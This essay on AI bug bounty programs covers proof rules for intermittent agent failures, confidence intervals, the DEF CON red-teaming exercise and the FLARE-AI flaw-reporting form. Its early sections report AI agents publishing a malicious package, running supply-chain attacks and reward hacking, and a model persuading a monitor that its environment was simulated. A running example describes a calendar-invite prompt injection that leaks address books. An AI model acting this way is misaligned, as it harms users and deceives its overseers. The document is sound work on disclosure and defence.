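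The reporter would then have to persuade a triager that the model was at fault. Anthropic had the complete transcripts in July and still put most of the blame on the setup. A triager with an hour could reasonably have closed the report as a configuration error. Among the published rules, OpenAI's test of "plausible and material harm" for its own agents would probably suit such a case best, because it sets no minimum success rate. Under most other rules, an outsider could prove the break-in but would find it very hard to prove the weakness in the model.

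### Long tasks and groups of agents

In a long task, an agent can make the bad judgment that leads to a harmful act many hours before the harm occurs. At about action 70, Mythos 5 settled on a plan to publish a malicious package, and it first published one at about action 1,400. A check that looked only for the published package would have detected nothing in between. Elastic's test container stops after five minutes, so it would have ended the run long before publication.

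To measure how the model's stated view changed over this period, Anthropic paused the record at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model chose its plan, about 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might. That share fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero when the model published the package. It rose to about 40% after the system condensed the model's record of its earlier work for the second time, which suggests that the accumulated record contributed to the decline. This is one run, so it doesn't show how common such drift is.

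Researchers can also approximate long tasks by linking shorter ones, as Thaman (2026) did in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, which tested 13 models on tasks with tempting shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) quotes Thaman's finding that the model's reasoning contained an explicit rationale in 72% of cheating episodes. Such a rationale helps reviewers who can read the reasoning, but a bounty reporter often sees only the agent's actions and final reply.

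Failures that involve many agents are harder still to reconstruct. METR (2026) used data from OpenAI to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. It had more than a thousand extremely long transcripts, so it delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable. A small part of the activity was also missing from the data. A bounty reporter would have had far less data. Anthropic's simulation of the attack tested a single agent that could read notes supposedly left by others, so it measured how an agent responds to such notes but not how a group of agents comes to write them.

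### Audits and monitoring

Companies can fairly reply that bounties were never meant to cover these failures. Bounties pay outsiders for flaws that outsiders can find, and a model's conduct in a 20-hour internal test is better examined by people with access to the records. Several organizations already do this. Anthropic has introduced monitors that halt a test when a model probes its boundaries, and it has given METR access to transcripts and staff for an independent investigation. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model attempted such attacks more often in pre-release tests than two earlier OpenAI models.

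Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that even tests like these come too late. The attack on Hugging Face arose well before the model's final version, so testing that version could not have caught it. Apollo wants outside evaluators to work inside AI companies with the same access as employees. It has an interest in this proposal because it is trying to become such an evaluator. But its argument about timing also applies to bounties, which usually cover released products.

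Monitoring can miss failures too. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* says that routine monitoring could have caught every case in its collection, because no agent had effectively disabled the monitors or erased the evidence. But when Anthropic tested one of its monitors on the PyPI incident, it flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. The monitor, also an AI model, accepted Mythos 5's claim that the environment was simulated. When Anthropic removed Mythos 5's reasoning from the record, the monitor flagged about 50%. Removing the research model's reasoning instead lowered the share flagged, because the monitor had relied on that model's admission of harm.

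Audits also cover only the situations someone has thought to test. Before these incidents, Anthropic had never tried a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. Users run into situations auditors haven't imagined. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of agents misbehaving, many about agents that did more than the user wanted. An AI classifier rated 121 of the reports as severe. Nobody has verified them, and few of the people who wrote them could reproduce the failure. But if a user can say when it happened and on which account, the company may be able to find the episode in its logs.

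## How to write a proof rule for failures that happen only sometimes

To receive reports of intermittent failures, a program has to accept evidence other than a demonstration that works on demand. One option is a flaw report, a structured report of an AI failure that may rest on statistics instead of a single exploit. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, define a flaw as unexpected behavior outside a model's intended purpose and scope. They use a spam filter to explain why one example is often not enough. Everyone expects a filter to miss some spam, so a report of one missed email has little use, and even thousands of them may only call for updating the training data. A report is valuable when it describes an easy way to get past the filter.

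### The DEF CON exercise

In August 2024, AI Village, which runs AI events at the DEF CON hacking conference, tested this kind of reporting in public. Participants looked for flaws in OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. A second model, WildGuard, was meant to block harmful requests and answers. Staff from the institute and from UL Research Institutes, a nonprofit that studies safety, acted as the company receiving reports. They paid for reports that gave them reason to change the model card, which describes what the model is for and how well it performs.

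AI Village argued beforehand that a company could dismiss any single bad answer as statistically irrelevant, so participants had to show that a model tended to give bad answers. *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, by a researcher at CSET, a Georgetown University policy center, gives an example of the difficulty. According to the model card, OLMo would refuse at least 95% of toxic questions about members of minority groups. If the true rate was 90%, a participant would have needed roughly 150 to 200 questions for an 80% chance of showing that the claim was false.

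*To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) reports that 495 participants filed 200 flaw reports and earned $7,400 of the $10,000 available. The panel asked whether each flaw was significant, whether the evidence supported it and whether it contradicted the model card. Most reports were sent back at the first stage of review because the flaw was insignificant. The most common problem was a single example of a failure that the panel already knew about. The panel had warned in AI Village's *Strategies for GRT2 Participants* that it had no interest in small collections of jailbreaks, but it still received many.

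During the first day, the panel split the rewards into $50 for an interesting single prompt and $500 for a systematic failure. Participants then found they could mass-produce jailbreaks at $50 each, so by the end of the day the panel had stopped paying the small reward for them. McGregor and colleagues still think the small reward was worthwhile. It kept one security engineer going when he was frustrated that the panel had turned down his single prompts, and he later won two $500 rewards and a $1,000 bonus for systematic work. He is only one person, and the panel coached him, but his case is a good argument for paying something for early evidence and capping how often anyone can collect.

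The winner of the prize for best single report asked OLMo about laws that did not exist, such as a Nevada bill on "AI Sanitation", and OLMo summarized them. He had eight prompts that worked with high probability, but the panel asked for 20 different ones before it would consider the larger reward. More runs of the same eight would have measured more precisely how often each one worked, but they wouldn't have shown that OLMo gave bad legal advice in general. He wrote 12 more, and the panel added a warning about professional advice to the model card.

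Several things went wrong in the judging. The organizers had connected WildGuard to OLMo more permissively than they intended. When WildGuard detected a harmful request, it prompted OLMo again with instructions to refuse instead of inserting a refusal, and OLMo sometimes didn't refuse. Participants didn't know this, and many of their reports reflected how the two models were connected. The software also gave participants no way to label each answer as safe or unsafe, so they described their results in free text. McGregor and colleagues consider such labeling the most powerful improvement they could make. The automatic scoring they tried instead was more confusing than useful.

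The panel also had to decide which answers were harmful, which could depend on the user's intentions or on local law and custom. On the second day it restricted reports to English because the judges had trouble grading answers in Japanese or Korean. According to CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024), the judges worked all weekend to assess every report by hand. Spot checks showed that claims in several reports did not match the reports' data.

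The judges could make those checks because the platform had recorded every prompt and answer. Participants therefore couldn't report only the attempts that had worked. A bounty program could get some of the same protection from its server records if reporters used designated test accounts. But OLMo was a chat model, with no inbox, tools or memory to reset between attempts, so we can learn little from the exercise about how hard it would be to re-run an attack on an agent.

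### FLARE-AI and the 2025 proposal

Some of the people behind the DEF CON exercise have since built a general reporting form. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) began *FLARE-AI* by comparing 12 existing systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. These ranged from 7 fields on an OpenAI form to 53 on one from MITRE, a nonprofit that maintains security databases. To identify the model, most systems asked only for its name, although developers said they also needed the version, the mode and the product through which the reporter had used it.

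The FLARE-AI reporting form starts with three yes-or-no questions: whether harm has already occurred, whether someone could exploit the flaw maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, the form doesn't accept the report and directs the reporter to the proper authorities. Otherwise, the answers determine which of up to 30 fields appear. Only six are required: who is reporting, which system is affected, what kind of flaw it is, what happened, what the impact was and when. The form produces a file that other organizations' software can read, and the reporter chooses who should receive it.

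Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations between June and August 2025. In some sessions, security researchers used early versions of the form to report real flaws they had already found. They ran into unclear terms and missing "unknown" options, which the team fixed. The security researchers wanted a short form, while the companies that receive reports wanted a detailed one.

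The short form leaves out too much for intermittent failures. Statistical measures are optional, so a report that an agent "sometimes" leaks data is complete without any counts. The paper's sample report, about an attack that extracted part of a model, describes the flaw's prevalence as "uncommon" without giving the number of attempts. FLARE-AI already shows or hides fields depending on earlier answers, so it could include a question about whether the failure happens every time and, if it doesn't, require the numbers of attempts and successes.

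Nobody has yet measured whether FLARE-AI increases reporting or speeds up triage. It was still a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organizations when Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre announced its release on July 1 in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (2026). During the consultation, security researchers warned that many near-identical reports, with small changes to the prompt, could flood the system.

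The form grew out of a broader proposal by Longpre and others. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) describes its three parts: a standard report template, legal and technical protection for people who test in good faith, and a center that would share reports among companies whose models may have the same flaw. Protection especially matters for statistical evidence, because someone who attacks an assistant fifty times to measure a success rate looks much like a real attacker, and the company may ban her account before she finishes. The center could combine weak evidence from different reporters. A related House bill from June, the *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2026), would have NIST develop a voluntary reporting program.

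### A rule to start from

None of these schemes tells a bounty program when to pay for an intermittent attack on an agent. A program could begin with wording like this and adjust the numbers:

> Tell us the product, version, settings and tools you tested, and what was in the account at the start. Attach a complete log of one success. Tell us how many attempts you made while searching, including failed attempts and those that used other wordings. Then make at least 20 fresh attempts with the final attack unchanged, and report all of them. We will re-run the attack, send you our log, and base our decision on both the success rate and the harm. After a fix, we will test again and tell you the new rate.

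Pan suggests similar evidence, including the minimum of 20 attempts, and gives 12 successes in 50 attempts as an example of a claim that a triager should be able to confirm or refute. Suppose a researcher gets that result against the email assistant by sending a calendar invitation with hidden text. When the user asks about the week ahead, the assistant sometimes sends the user's address book to an outside address.

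### What to record

The researcher may not be able to see which version of the model she is using. A program that requires the exact version will then get guesses or no report at all. It could instead accept the time of the test and a session or account identifier, which its staff can match to server records. The rule should also specify which settings count, normally the ones that customers use.

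The starting state includes everything else the assistant might read or remember, such as other invitations, earlier conversations and connected tools. HackerOne advises programs to provide a resettable test environment with dummy data, and to announce any emergency patch with its time and version. Resetting the account lets each attempt start from the same state. A researcher who can't reset it can create a new account for each attempt, which is slow, or reuse one account and risk that the assistant's memory of earlier attempts affects later ones.

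When records are poor, an honest researcher and honest staff can get very different results. If the researcher reports 12 successes in 50 attempts and staff get none in 50, chance is a very unlikely explanation. Someone may have used a different version or toolset, so staff should compare the conditions before they accuse the researcher of making up the result.

The log of one success should include the hostile text, the user's request, each tool call and the final effect. For the address book, a planted fake contact can serve the same purpose as the fake invoice in the earlier test. A screenshot of the assistant saying it sent the contacts isn't enough. A program that accepts screenshots probably won't be able to match some successful reports to anything in its records.

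The reporter also needs to define success before counting. One person might count an address book in an unsent draft as a success, and another might not. If she labels every attempt and attaches the logs, staff can check a sample of her labels, which the DEF CON judges couldn't easily do. If staff read the same logs and get a different count, the definition is too vague.

### How many attempts

A success rate of 12 in 50 is 24%, but another 50 attempts would probably give a slightly different figure. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. The Wilson interval is a common choice for proportions because it works reasonably well with small samples and low rates. If p is the observed rate, n the number of attempts and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are:

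(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 12 successes in 50 attempts, the interval runs from about 14% to 37%. About 95% of intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate. The next table shows how the interval narrows with more attempts. The last column gives the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate when none of the n attempts succeeds, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Attempts | Successes | 95% Wilson interval | Highest plausible rate after no successes |
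|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 6% to 51% | 26% |
| 20 | 5 | 11% to 47% | 14% |
| 50 | 12 | 14% to 37% | 6% |
| 100 | 24 | 17% to 33% | 3% |
| 200 | 48 | 19% to 30% | 1.5% |

Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many attempts. For most reports, 20 to 50 attempts should be enough, since staff will run their own. Requiring 200 would give a better estimate but discourage people who have to make each attempt by hand. If a program sets the number too high, nearly all its reports may come from people with automated tools.

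These intervals assume that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. If the researcher made ten attempts on each of five accounts, and some accounts were more vulnerable than others, those 50 attempts would contain less information than one attempt on each of 50 accounts. A standard correction divides the number of attempts by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of attempts per account and r is the share of the variance that lies between accounts. If r is 0.2, the 50 attempts count as about 18 independent attempts, and the interval widens to roughly 10–47%. The rule should therefore require results by account and by request, not just the total.

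The claim determines what should vary between attempts. A researcher who wants to show how often one invitation works under stated conditions should repeat it under those conditions. If she wants to show that the assistant obeys hidden text in invitations generally, she needs many different invitations, as the DEF CON winner needed many different legal questions.

### Fresh attempts after a search

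A researcher who tries many attacks will find some that look better than they are. Suppose she writes 1,000 prompts that each work 2% of the time and runs each one ten times. The chance that a given prompt succeeds at least twice is:

1 − 0.98^10 − 10 × 0.02 × 0.98^9 = 1.6%

About 16 of the 1,000 prompts will therefore succeed at least twice. If she reports one of these as "2 in 10", she is claiming a 20% success rate, ten times the true rate of 2%. Her report of each attempt is accurate, but she chose the prompt because it succeeded unusually often by chance. A confidence interval doesn't correct this error. The Wilson interval for 2 in 10 runs from 6% to 51%, which excludes the true rate.

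Running the prompts again solves the problem because earlier luck doesn't carry over. If she ran each of the 16 prompts another 50 times, she would expect about one success from each. Suppose that ten of the original 1,000 prompts really work 20% of the time. About six of those ten would succeed at least twice in the first round, and so would about 16 others by luck. In the second round, the six would succeed about ten times each and the lucky ones about once, so she could usually tell them apart.

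The program should still ask for the results of the search. In the first example, the reporter would have made 10,000 attempts and had about 200 successes, which is good evidence that prompts of this type work about 2% of the time. That rate may matter if an attacker can send thousands of them. The Eclipse Foundation's *The Vulnerability Report Is Dead. Long Live the Prompt!* recommends asking for similar information when an AI has found a bug in ordinary software, including the AI's instructions, its tools and the number of runs and retries. It warns that an AI's finished report may leave out failed attempts. A reporter who relied on an AI may not know about those failures unless she kept its logs.

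Some reporters will leave out the search anyway. A program can suspect this if its staff consistently measure lower success rates than reporters do. A small gap is normal even with honest reporters, because people are more likely to report an attack when it has done well. If reporters keep their search separate from their fresh attempts, the gap should mostly disappear.

### How staff should re-run the attack

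If the calendar attack works 24% of the time, ten attempts by staff will all fail about 6% of the time. Ten failures would therefore be fairly strong evidence against the claim, but a program that rejected reports on that basis would wrongly reject about six of every 100 valid reports like this one. The true rate could also be lower than the researcher's estimate. At 14%, the bottom of her interval, ten attempts would all fail 22% of the time. Even after ten failures, the true rate could still be as high as 26%.

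Staff can choose the number of attempts from the bottom of the reporter's interval. If that lower limit is L, they need n attempts to keep the chance of seeing none at 5% or less, where:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − L)

This gives 20 attempts for 12 successes in 50, and 41 attempts for the invoice attack, which had 6 successes in 40 and an interval from about 7% to 29%. A fixed number such as ten would be too few for both. Staff can stop early once they have enough successes to make a decision.

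Replaying the researcher's log first takes little effort and may catch a simple mistake, but staff need re-runs to check the rate. They should use the conditions in the report, including the user's request, before trying others. If every attempt fails, they should ask the researcher to check the setup rather than close the report.

The company also needs to let the researcher check its work. Cattell and colleagues note that vendors might reject valid reports on statistical grounds that outsiders can't verify. They propose an independent panel for disputes, and AI Village arranged for outside experts to hear appeals at DEF CON. An easier first step is to send the researcher the full log of the staff's attempts to reproduce the failure. If researchers who receive the logs often find errors in the setup, the program needs to improve how it re-runs their attacks.

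### Deciding on rate and harm together

Suppose staff get 4 successes in 20 attempts. Combined with the researcher's results, that makes 16 in 70, with an interval from about 15% to 34%. If an attacker sent the invitation to 10,000 customers and each one asked about the week ahead, the assistant would leak roughly 1,500 to 3,400 address books. The company would want to fix the flaw at either end of that range, so it can stop testing. More testing would be worthwhile if the decision depended on whether the rate was 15% or 34%.

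Some harms don't need a measured rate. Cattell and colleagues describe a range from incidents a developer would consider unacceptable even once to failures that matter only across very large numbers of cases. An unauthorized transfer of a customer's savings might belong at the first end, and an occasional misfiled email at the other. A program could publish a short list of effects for which one confirmed success is enough, and ask for a rate only for other effects.

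The decision should also account for how many targets an attacker can reach and how many times they can try. If staff consider only the success rate, they will accept reports that engineers complain are trivial and reject reports that later match serious incidents.

Pan recommends paying in proportion to the demonstrated success rate, but this makes each payment depend on a noisy measurement. Suppose a program pays more for rates of at least 20%. If the calendar attack works 24% of the time and staff make 20 attempts, they will measure less than 20% about a quarter of the time, and the researcher will earn less through bad luck. Proportional payment also gives her a reason to delay her report while she improves the attack.

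It would probably be better to pay mainly for the harm and add a modest bonus for reliability, as Google did in its kernel exploit program. HackerOne suggests minimum rewards for AI flaws of $200 for low severity, $2,000 for high and $5,000 for critical. For the calendar attack, a program could pay the full amount for its severity once staff had confirmed it, then add perhaps 25% if the attack succeeded more than 80% of the time. If researchers start arguing about one or two successes, the bonus or the gaps between payment levels are too large.

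### Testing the fix

If staff see no successes in ten attempts after a repair, they still can't rule out the original 24% success rate. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is now below 5%, they need 59 attempts without a success, and to show that it is below 1%, they need 299. If they see 3 successes in 50 attempts, the 95% confidence interval is about 2% to 16%, so the repair has probably reduced the risk but hasn't removed it.

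Running the attack on the old version at the same time helps show that the repair made the difference. Cattell and colleagues note that outsiders usually can't do this with a hosted model, because they can't see or choose the version. The company may be able to. It should also test new wordings and, ideally, ask the original researcher to try again, because a repair may stop only the exact text in her report. If someone reports the same leak a week later using a slightly different invitation, staff probably tested too few variations.

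Pan thinks the company should set a deadline for reducing the risk, for example by adding a filter or restricting a tool, rather than wait until it can retrain the model. He also wants public notices to give the attack's remaining success rate. Attackers could use that number to judge whether the attack is still worth trying, so a company may prefer to tell only the researcher until the rate is very low.

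### What this costs and how to limit abuse

At Elastic's prices, repeating the whole reproduction step 20 times would cost $16 to $98 per report. A short task should cost less, since staff need to build the test environment only once. Twenty attempts at a ten-hour task would take 200 hours of running time. Staff might then restart the agent from a saved point shortly before the failure, as Anthropic did in its investigations, though this measures the failure rate from that point and not from the beginning of the task.

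Statistical evidence also makes it easier to invent or exaggerate a result. AI Village warned before the DEF CON exercise that "lying with statistics is possible on both sides". Suppose the calendar attack really works 5% of the time and the researcher claims 24%. If staff make 20 attempts and treat one success as confirmation, they will confirm her claim 64% of the time. If they require three successes, they will confirm it only 8% of the time. An attack that really works 24% of the time would still pass 89% of the time. An attack that works 5% of the time and fails the test may still deserve a smaller payment if the harm is serious.

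The remedies in the next table deal with different parts of the problem.

| Remedy | Main benefit | Main drawback | Effect on intermittent flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refundable deposit | Discourages careless and invented reports | Keeps out people who can't risk the money | Harmful if a failed re-run can cost the deposit |
| Re-tests by the program | Catches invented or selected results | Takes computing and staff time, and reporters must trust the company | Helpful if staff make enough attempts |
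| Unpaid track for unproven reports | Preserves credible reports for later comparison | Gives people little reason to do more work | Helpful if the program pays once the flaw is confirmed |
| Small, capped payment | Gives people a reason to continue | May attract many trivial reports | Helpful if it leads to better evidence |

A deposit can bring back the bias the new rule was meant to remove. Suppose reporters pay $50 and lose it if staff see no successes in ten attempts. Someone who made up an attack would always lose the money. The person who found the calendar attack would lose it 6% of the time, which she might accept, but someone who found a real attack with a 5% success rate would lose it 60% of the time. A program that uses deposits should keep the money only when it finds evidence of fabrication, such as logs that don't match its records.

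The program's own re-tests are the best protection against false statistics, because payment then depends on results the reporter didn't produce. But staff can't run hundreds of attempts for every report. They could re-test the reports of the most serious harm first, and quickly check the logs to screen out reports whose data contradict their claims.

Reports that staff can't confirm or don't have time to test could go into the unpaid track. The program should record the date of each report and pay the original reporter if later evidence confirms the flaw. Otherwise the track will resemble the feedback buttons that some companies already use, and experienced researchers will ignore it. The *Responsible Disclosure Policy* of Transluce, which evaluates AI systems, separates reproducible security vulnerabilities that have a specific fix from behavioral flaws, which make up most of what Transluce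 finds. That division works for an evaluator deciding when to publish. But a bounty program could misuse the unpaid track if it made the same division and paid only for the first category, because most failures of judgment by agents would then go unpaid, however well the reporter had measured them.

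## How to test whether a proof rule has biased the findings

A program's accepted reports can't show which flaws its proof rule excluded. If 2% of accepted reports describe intermittent flaws, such flaws may be rare, or the rule may have excluded most of them. The best evidence would come from running similar programs under different proof rules and comparing the kinds of flaw each one finds. No published study appears to have done this.

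### The nearest evidence

Oyama and colleagues modeled the effect of stricter entry rules mathematically and named empirical work as the natural next step. Wang and colleagues studied a change in Google's rewards, not in its proof rule.

In *Investigating Vulnerability Disclosures in Open-Source Software*, Ayala, Tung and Garcia (2025) read 250 bounty reports that had received a CVE number and sorted them by their main form of proof. Videos or screenshots were the most common, at 32%. Maintainers accepted 55% of these visual reports with no comment or a brief thank-you, compared with 36% of those with step-by-step guides and 21% of those with a specially made input file. Ayala and colleagues think this favors flaws that are easy to show on a screen, such as cross-site scripting.

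They also found that 70% of published security advisories that had a CVE number and did not come from the US national database included a proof of concept. Of another 172 advisories that had no number and, in their view, no valid reason for lacking one, only 8% did. This fits the idea that proof helps a flaw get recognized, but people who take the trouble to write a demonstration may also be more likely to request a number.

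A proof requirement can exclude real problems. Oyama and colleagues cite the security company GitGuardian, which described reports of leaked private keys that triagers had closed as "informative" because they lacked proof of exploitation. Getting that proof would have meant attacking a live system. A few such cases show that the problem exists but not how common it is. To find out, a program has to test its own rule, and there are at least five ways to do so.

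### Re-examining rejected reports

Suppose a program rejected 4,000 reports last year. Staff draw 200 of them at random, examine them more carefully and find 10 real flaws. That is 5%, with a 95% interval of 3% to 9%, so the program probably rejected between 110 and 360 real flaws.

This shows that triage makes mistakes, but staff have to compare kinds of flaw to find bias. Suppose 7 of the 10 were intermittent and 3 worked every time. Scaled up to all 4,000 rejections, that is about 140 intermittent flaws and 60 reliable ones. If the program accepted 20 intermittent and 300 reliable flaws in the same year, triage accepted about 13% of the real intermittent flaws it received and 83% of the reliable ones. These estimates are rough because they rest on ten flaws. But even at the ends of the 95% intervals that make the gap smallest, the rates would be 23% and 63%.

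The new examination must be more thorough than the original. Three attempts would again miss most attacks that work 15% of the time, while 20 would miss only about 4% of them. Staff should also test the version of the agent that the reporter used, if the company still has it.

Reviewers who know that a colleague rejected a report may defer to that decision. To reduce this, the program can mix in some accepted reports and hide all the earlier decisions. It should also hide the reporters' names, because Zheng and colleagues found that people with higher reputations had an advantage.

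### Planting flaws

Re-examining rejected reports can't reveal flaws that nobody reported. To study those, a program can plant its own flaws and see which ones people find. *Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch* suggests planting bugs partly to measure participation, because an organization often can't tell from the reports it receives how many people are searching.

To test a proof rule, the program would plant two sets of flaws that differ only in how often they succeed. A test version of the email assistant could contain 20 flaws that leak a fake document 90% of the time and 20 that leak it 15% of the time. A model's own behavior is hard to control that precisely, so the company could use a random-number generator to decide whether each hidden instruction takes effect.

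Suppose researchers who must show an attack that works on demand report 14 of the 20 reliable flaws (70%, with an interval of 48% to 85%) and 4 of the 20 intermittent ones (20%, with an interval of 8% to 42%). They clearly report reliable flaws more often, but some of this gap would exist under any rule, because a researcher who tries an attack once will usually miss an intermittent flaw.

To isolate the rule's effect, the program could randomly assign half the researchers to a rule that accepts a measured success rate as proof. If that group reported 15 reliable flaws and 9 intermittent ones, the gap would shrink from ten flaws to six, which would suggest that the stricter rule caused about 40% of it. With only 20 flaws of each kind, the difference between 4 and 9 could easily be due to chance, so the program would need more flaws or several groups of researchers.

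The company's logs would also record each time someone triggered a planted flaw. Staff could then count the people who triggered one and never reported it, which is otherwise very hard to observe. Some of them may not have noticed what happened, so a short survey afterward would help identify them.

Planting too many flaws in one place can distort the results. In *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025), Llama 3.3 70B found 94% of the flaws in C files that contained one each, but only 46% in files that contained nine. Newer models may do better. Still, many bounty hunters now search with AI, so if a program planted 40 flaws in a small product, they might miss many for reasons unrelated to the proof rule.

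The choice of which flaws to plant also matters. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026) compared the findings of Claude Opus 4.6 with those of a scanner made by Snyk, a security company. The model found all the code injection flaws but none of the cross-site request forgery flaws, in which one website makes a visitor's browser send an unwanted request to another. A program that planted only code injection flaws could conclude that its researchers missed nothing. Snyk used its own scanner's findings as the answer key, so some of the model's apparent misses may be the scanner's mistakes.

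Staff can plant only the kinds of flaw they already know about. An agent that grows careless over several weeks would be hard to build on purpose, so the test provides little evidence about such failures.

### Comparing findings before and after a rule change

A program that has tightened its rule can compare its findings before and after the change. The study of Google's rewards is a good model. Wang and colleagues counted distinct vulnerabilities instead of reports, and compared the 18 months before the rewards changed in July 2024 with the six months after. They also tracked two Google programs whose rewards stayed the same, and ended the main study in December 2024, before AI tools for writing bug reports became common.

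Even with these precautions, the overall effect was unclear. The program received about 13 more vulnerabilities a month after the change, a rise of 37%. After allowing for existing trends, Wang and colleagues estimated a jump of 10 a month, with an interval from a fall of 8 to a rise of 28. The evidence was stronger for bugs in the most sensitive systems. A new proof rule could likewise change the mix of findings without clearly changing the total, so a program should count each kind of flaw separately.

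For example, intermittent findings might fall from six a month to two after a program tightens its proof rule, but only from six to five in a similar program that kept its old rule. The stricter rule would then seem to have removed about three intermittent findings a month.

A change in the total number of findings can make shares misleading, so the program should look at counts as well. For example, if AI tools help people find 270 reliable flaws instead of 90, and they still find 10 intermittent ones, the intermittent share falls from 10% to under 4%.

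Programs also tend to change several things at once, as GitHub did when it tightened its proof and scope rules together. Bounty platforms make their own changes too. Oyama and colleagues note that Immunefi now limits new researchers to one report a day until they have earned a reward. HackerOne's chief executive writes in *AI Won't Make Bug Bounty Hunters Obsolete. It Makes Them Indispensable* (Sprague, 2026) that the company's triagers now give priority to people with a record of valid, reproducible findings, and that other reports wait longer. A HackerOne client that tightened its own proof rule this year might therefore see fewer intermittent findings even if the rule had no effect.

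A company with several products could avoid much of this confusion by introducing the new rule for a random half of them and leaving scope and rewards unchanged. Because people can take months to find a bug, a drop in reports in the first few weeks suggests that they are holding back flaws they have already found. A slower decline suggests that they have stopped looking.

It is much harder to learn whether the missing reports led to harm. In Oyama and colleagues' main example, a company needs at least 13 reports to detect the drop in valid severe findings, but at least 112 breaches to detect the rise in successful attacks. Few companies would have that many breaches to study.

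### Comparing findings with real incidents

Incidents come to light without anyone filing a bounty report, so they can reveal flaws that were never reported to a bounty program. Piao and colleagues compared incidents with companies' policies because they didn't have the accepted reports. They began with 1,130 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection that relies heavily on news stories, and linked 320 of them to 47 companies. (One passage of the paper gives 319.) They also reviewed 359 papers from four security conferences, of which 260, the figure in the abstract, remained after they removed papers on other subjects, such as using AI to detect attacks.

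The policies and the research resembled each other more than either resembled the incidents. Both mostly concerned technical attacks, such as copying a model or manipulating its input. Of the incidents, 26% involved discrimination or toxic content, 25% involved system failures and limitations, and 15% involved misinformation. Only 5% of the companies surveyed accepted reports about discrimination, toxic content and misinformation, which together made up 41% of the incidents. Companies were also late to accept reports of model extraction attacks. Researchers published the first such attack in 2016, and no company in the survey said it would accept reports of them until 2023.

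Proof rules probably explain little of this mismatch. OpenAI, for example, had placed misinformation "strictly out of scope", so it would have rejected even a perfectly documented case. The incident data are biased toward misinformation, because it is public and attracts journalists, while a company can quietly fix a data leak. The data also end in December 2024, when few people used agents.

To test its proof rule, a program would first set aside incidents outside its scope. It could then check whether intermittent failures are more common among the remaining incidents than among its accepted reports. Staff should also search the rejected reports for earlier warnings. If triage closed a report of the same flaw as unreproducible months before the incident, that is good evidence against the rule. Facebook had this kind of evidence when someone posted on its chief executive's timeline.

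Finding no such match would be weaker evidence in the rule's favor. Oyama and colleagues cite research showing that the vulnerabilities attackers exploit differ systematically from those that bounty hunters report. They also cite data from the research organization RAND showing that two parties discovered the same vulnerability less than 1% of the time within 90 days and about 40% of the time over 14 years. A rejected flaw could therefore remain dangerous for years before an attacker found it.

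### Estimating unseen flaws from the overlap between teams

Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by marking the animals they catch, releasing them, and counting how many marked ones turn up in a later catch. Software engineers use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many defects an inspection missed. Two teams search the same product independently. If they find n₁ and n₂ flaws, and m of these are the same, the estimated total is:

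n₁ × n₂ / m

A large overlap suggests that few flaws remain. Chapman's correction, commonly used for small numbers, is (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)/(m + 1) − 1.

The estimate can be badly wrong when some flaws are harder to find than others. Suppose an agent has 100 flaws, of which 50 are easy to find and 50 are subtle. Each team has an 80% chance of finding each easy flaw and a 10% chance of finding each subtle one.

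| | Easy flaws | Subtle flaws | All flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Expected finds by each team | 40 | 5 | 45 |
| Expected finds shared by both | 32 | 0.5 | 32.5 |
| Expected finds by at least one team | 48 | 9.5 | 57.5 |

With these averages, the formula gives 45 × 45 / 32.5, or about 62, and Chapman's version gives the same answer. The program would estimate that about 5 flaws remained, when the true number is about 42, nearly all of them subtle.

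The error arises because each team finds mostly easy flaws, which the other team is also likely to find. Each team finds 72% of what the other found but only 45% of all the flaws, and the formula applies the 72% to all flaws.

If staff could sort the flaws into easy and subtle ones, they could make a separate estimate for each group, and the averages would give 50 for each. But there is a 61% chance that the teams would find no subtle flaw in common. The formula would then divide by zero, and Chapman's version would give about 35 if each team had found five subtle flaws.

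Shared methods make the problem worse. If both teams used a tool that couldn't detect subtle flaws, each would find about 40 flaws, and 32 of those would be the same. The estimate would then be 50, missing the other 50. Sprague warns that people who rely on the same few AI models also share those models' blind spots. HackerOne, which sells access to human researchers, has a commercial interest in this claim, but Cloudflare, which runs security services for websites, also says that using a single model limits coverage because it tends to examine code in the same way each time.

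A proof rule, like a shared tool, can lead both teams to leave out the same kinds of flaws. If both must demonstrate each flaw on demand, they will leave out most of the intermittent ones, and the overlap in their findings will be little help in estimating what the rule removed. The teams therefore have to report everything they suspect, including flaws they can't reproduce.

That creates a different problem, because false reports push the estimate up. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), a paper about tracing the connections within a large mathematical proof, explains why. Suppose one team has found all 100 real flaws, and the other reports 60, of which 30 are real. The formula gives 100 × 60 / 30, or 200, twice the true number. Staff would have to check every suspected flaw with enough attempts before using the formula. Teams that divide the work also inflate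 the estimate, because they have little chance of finding the same flaws.

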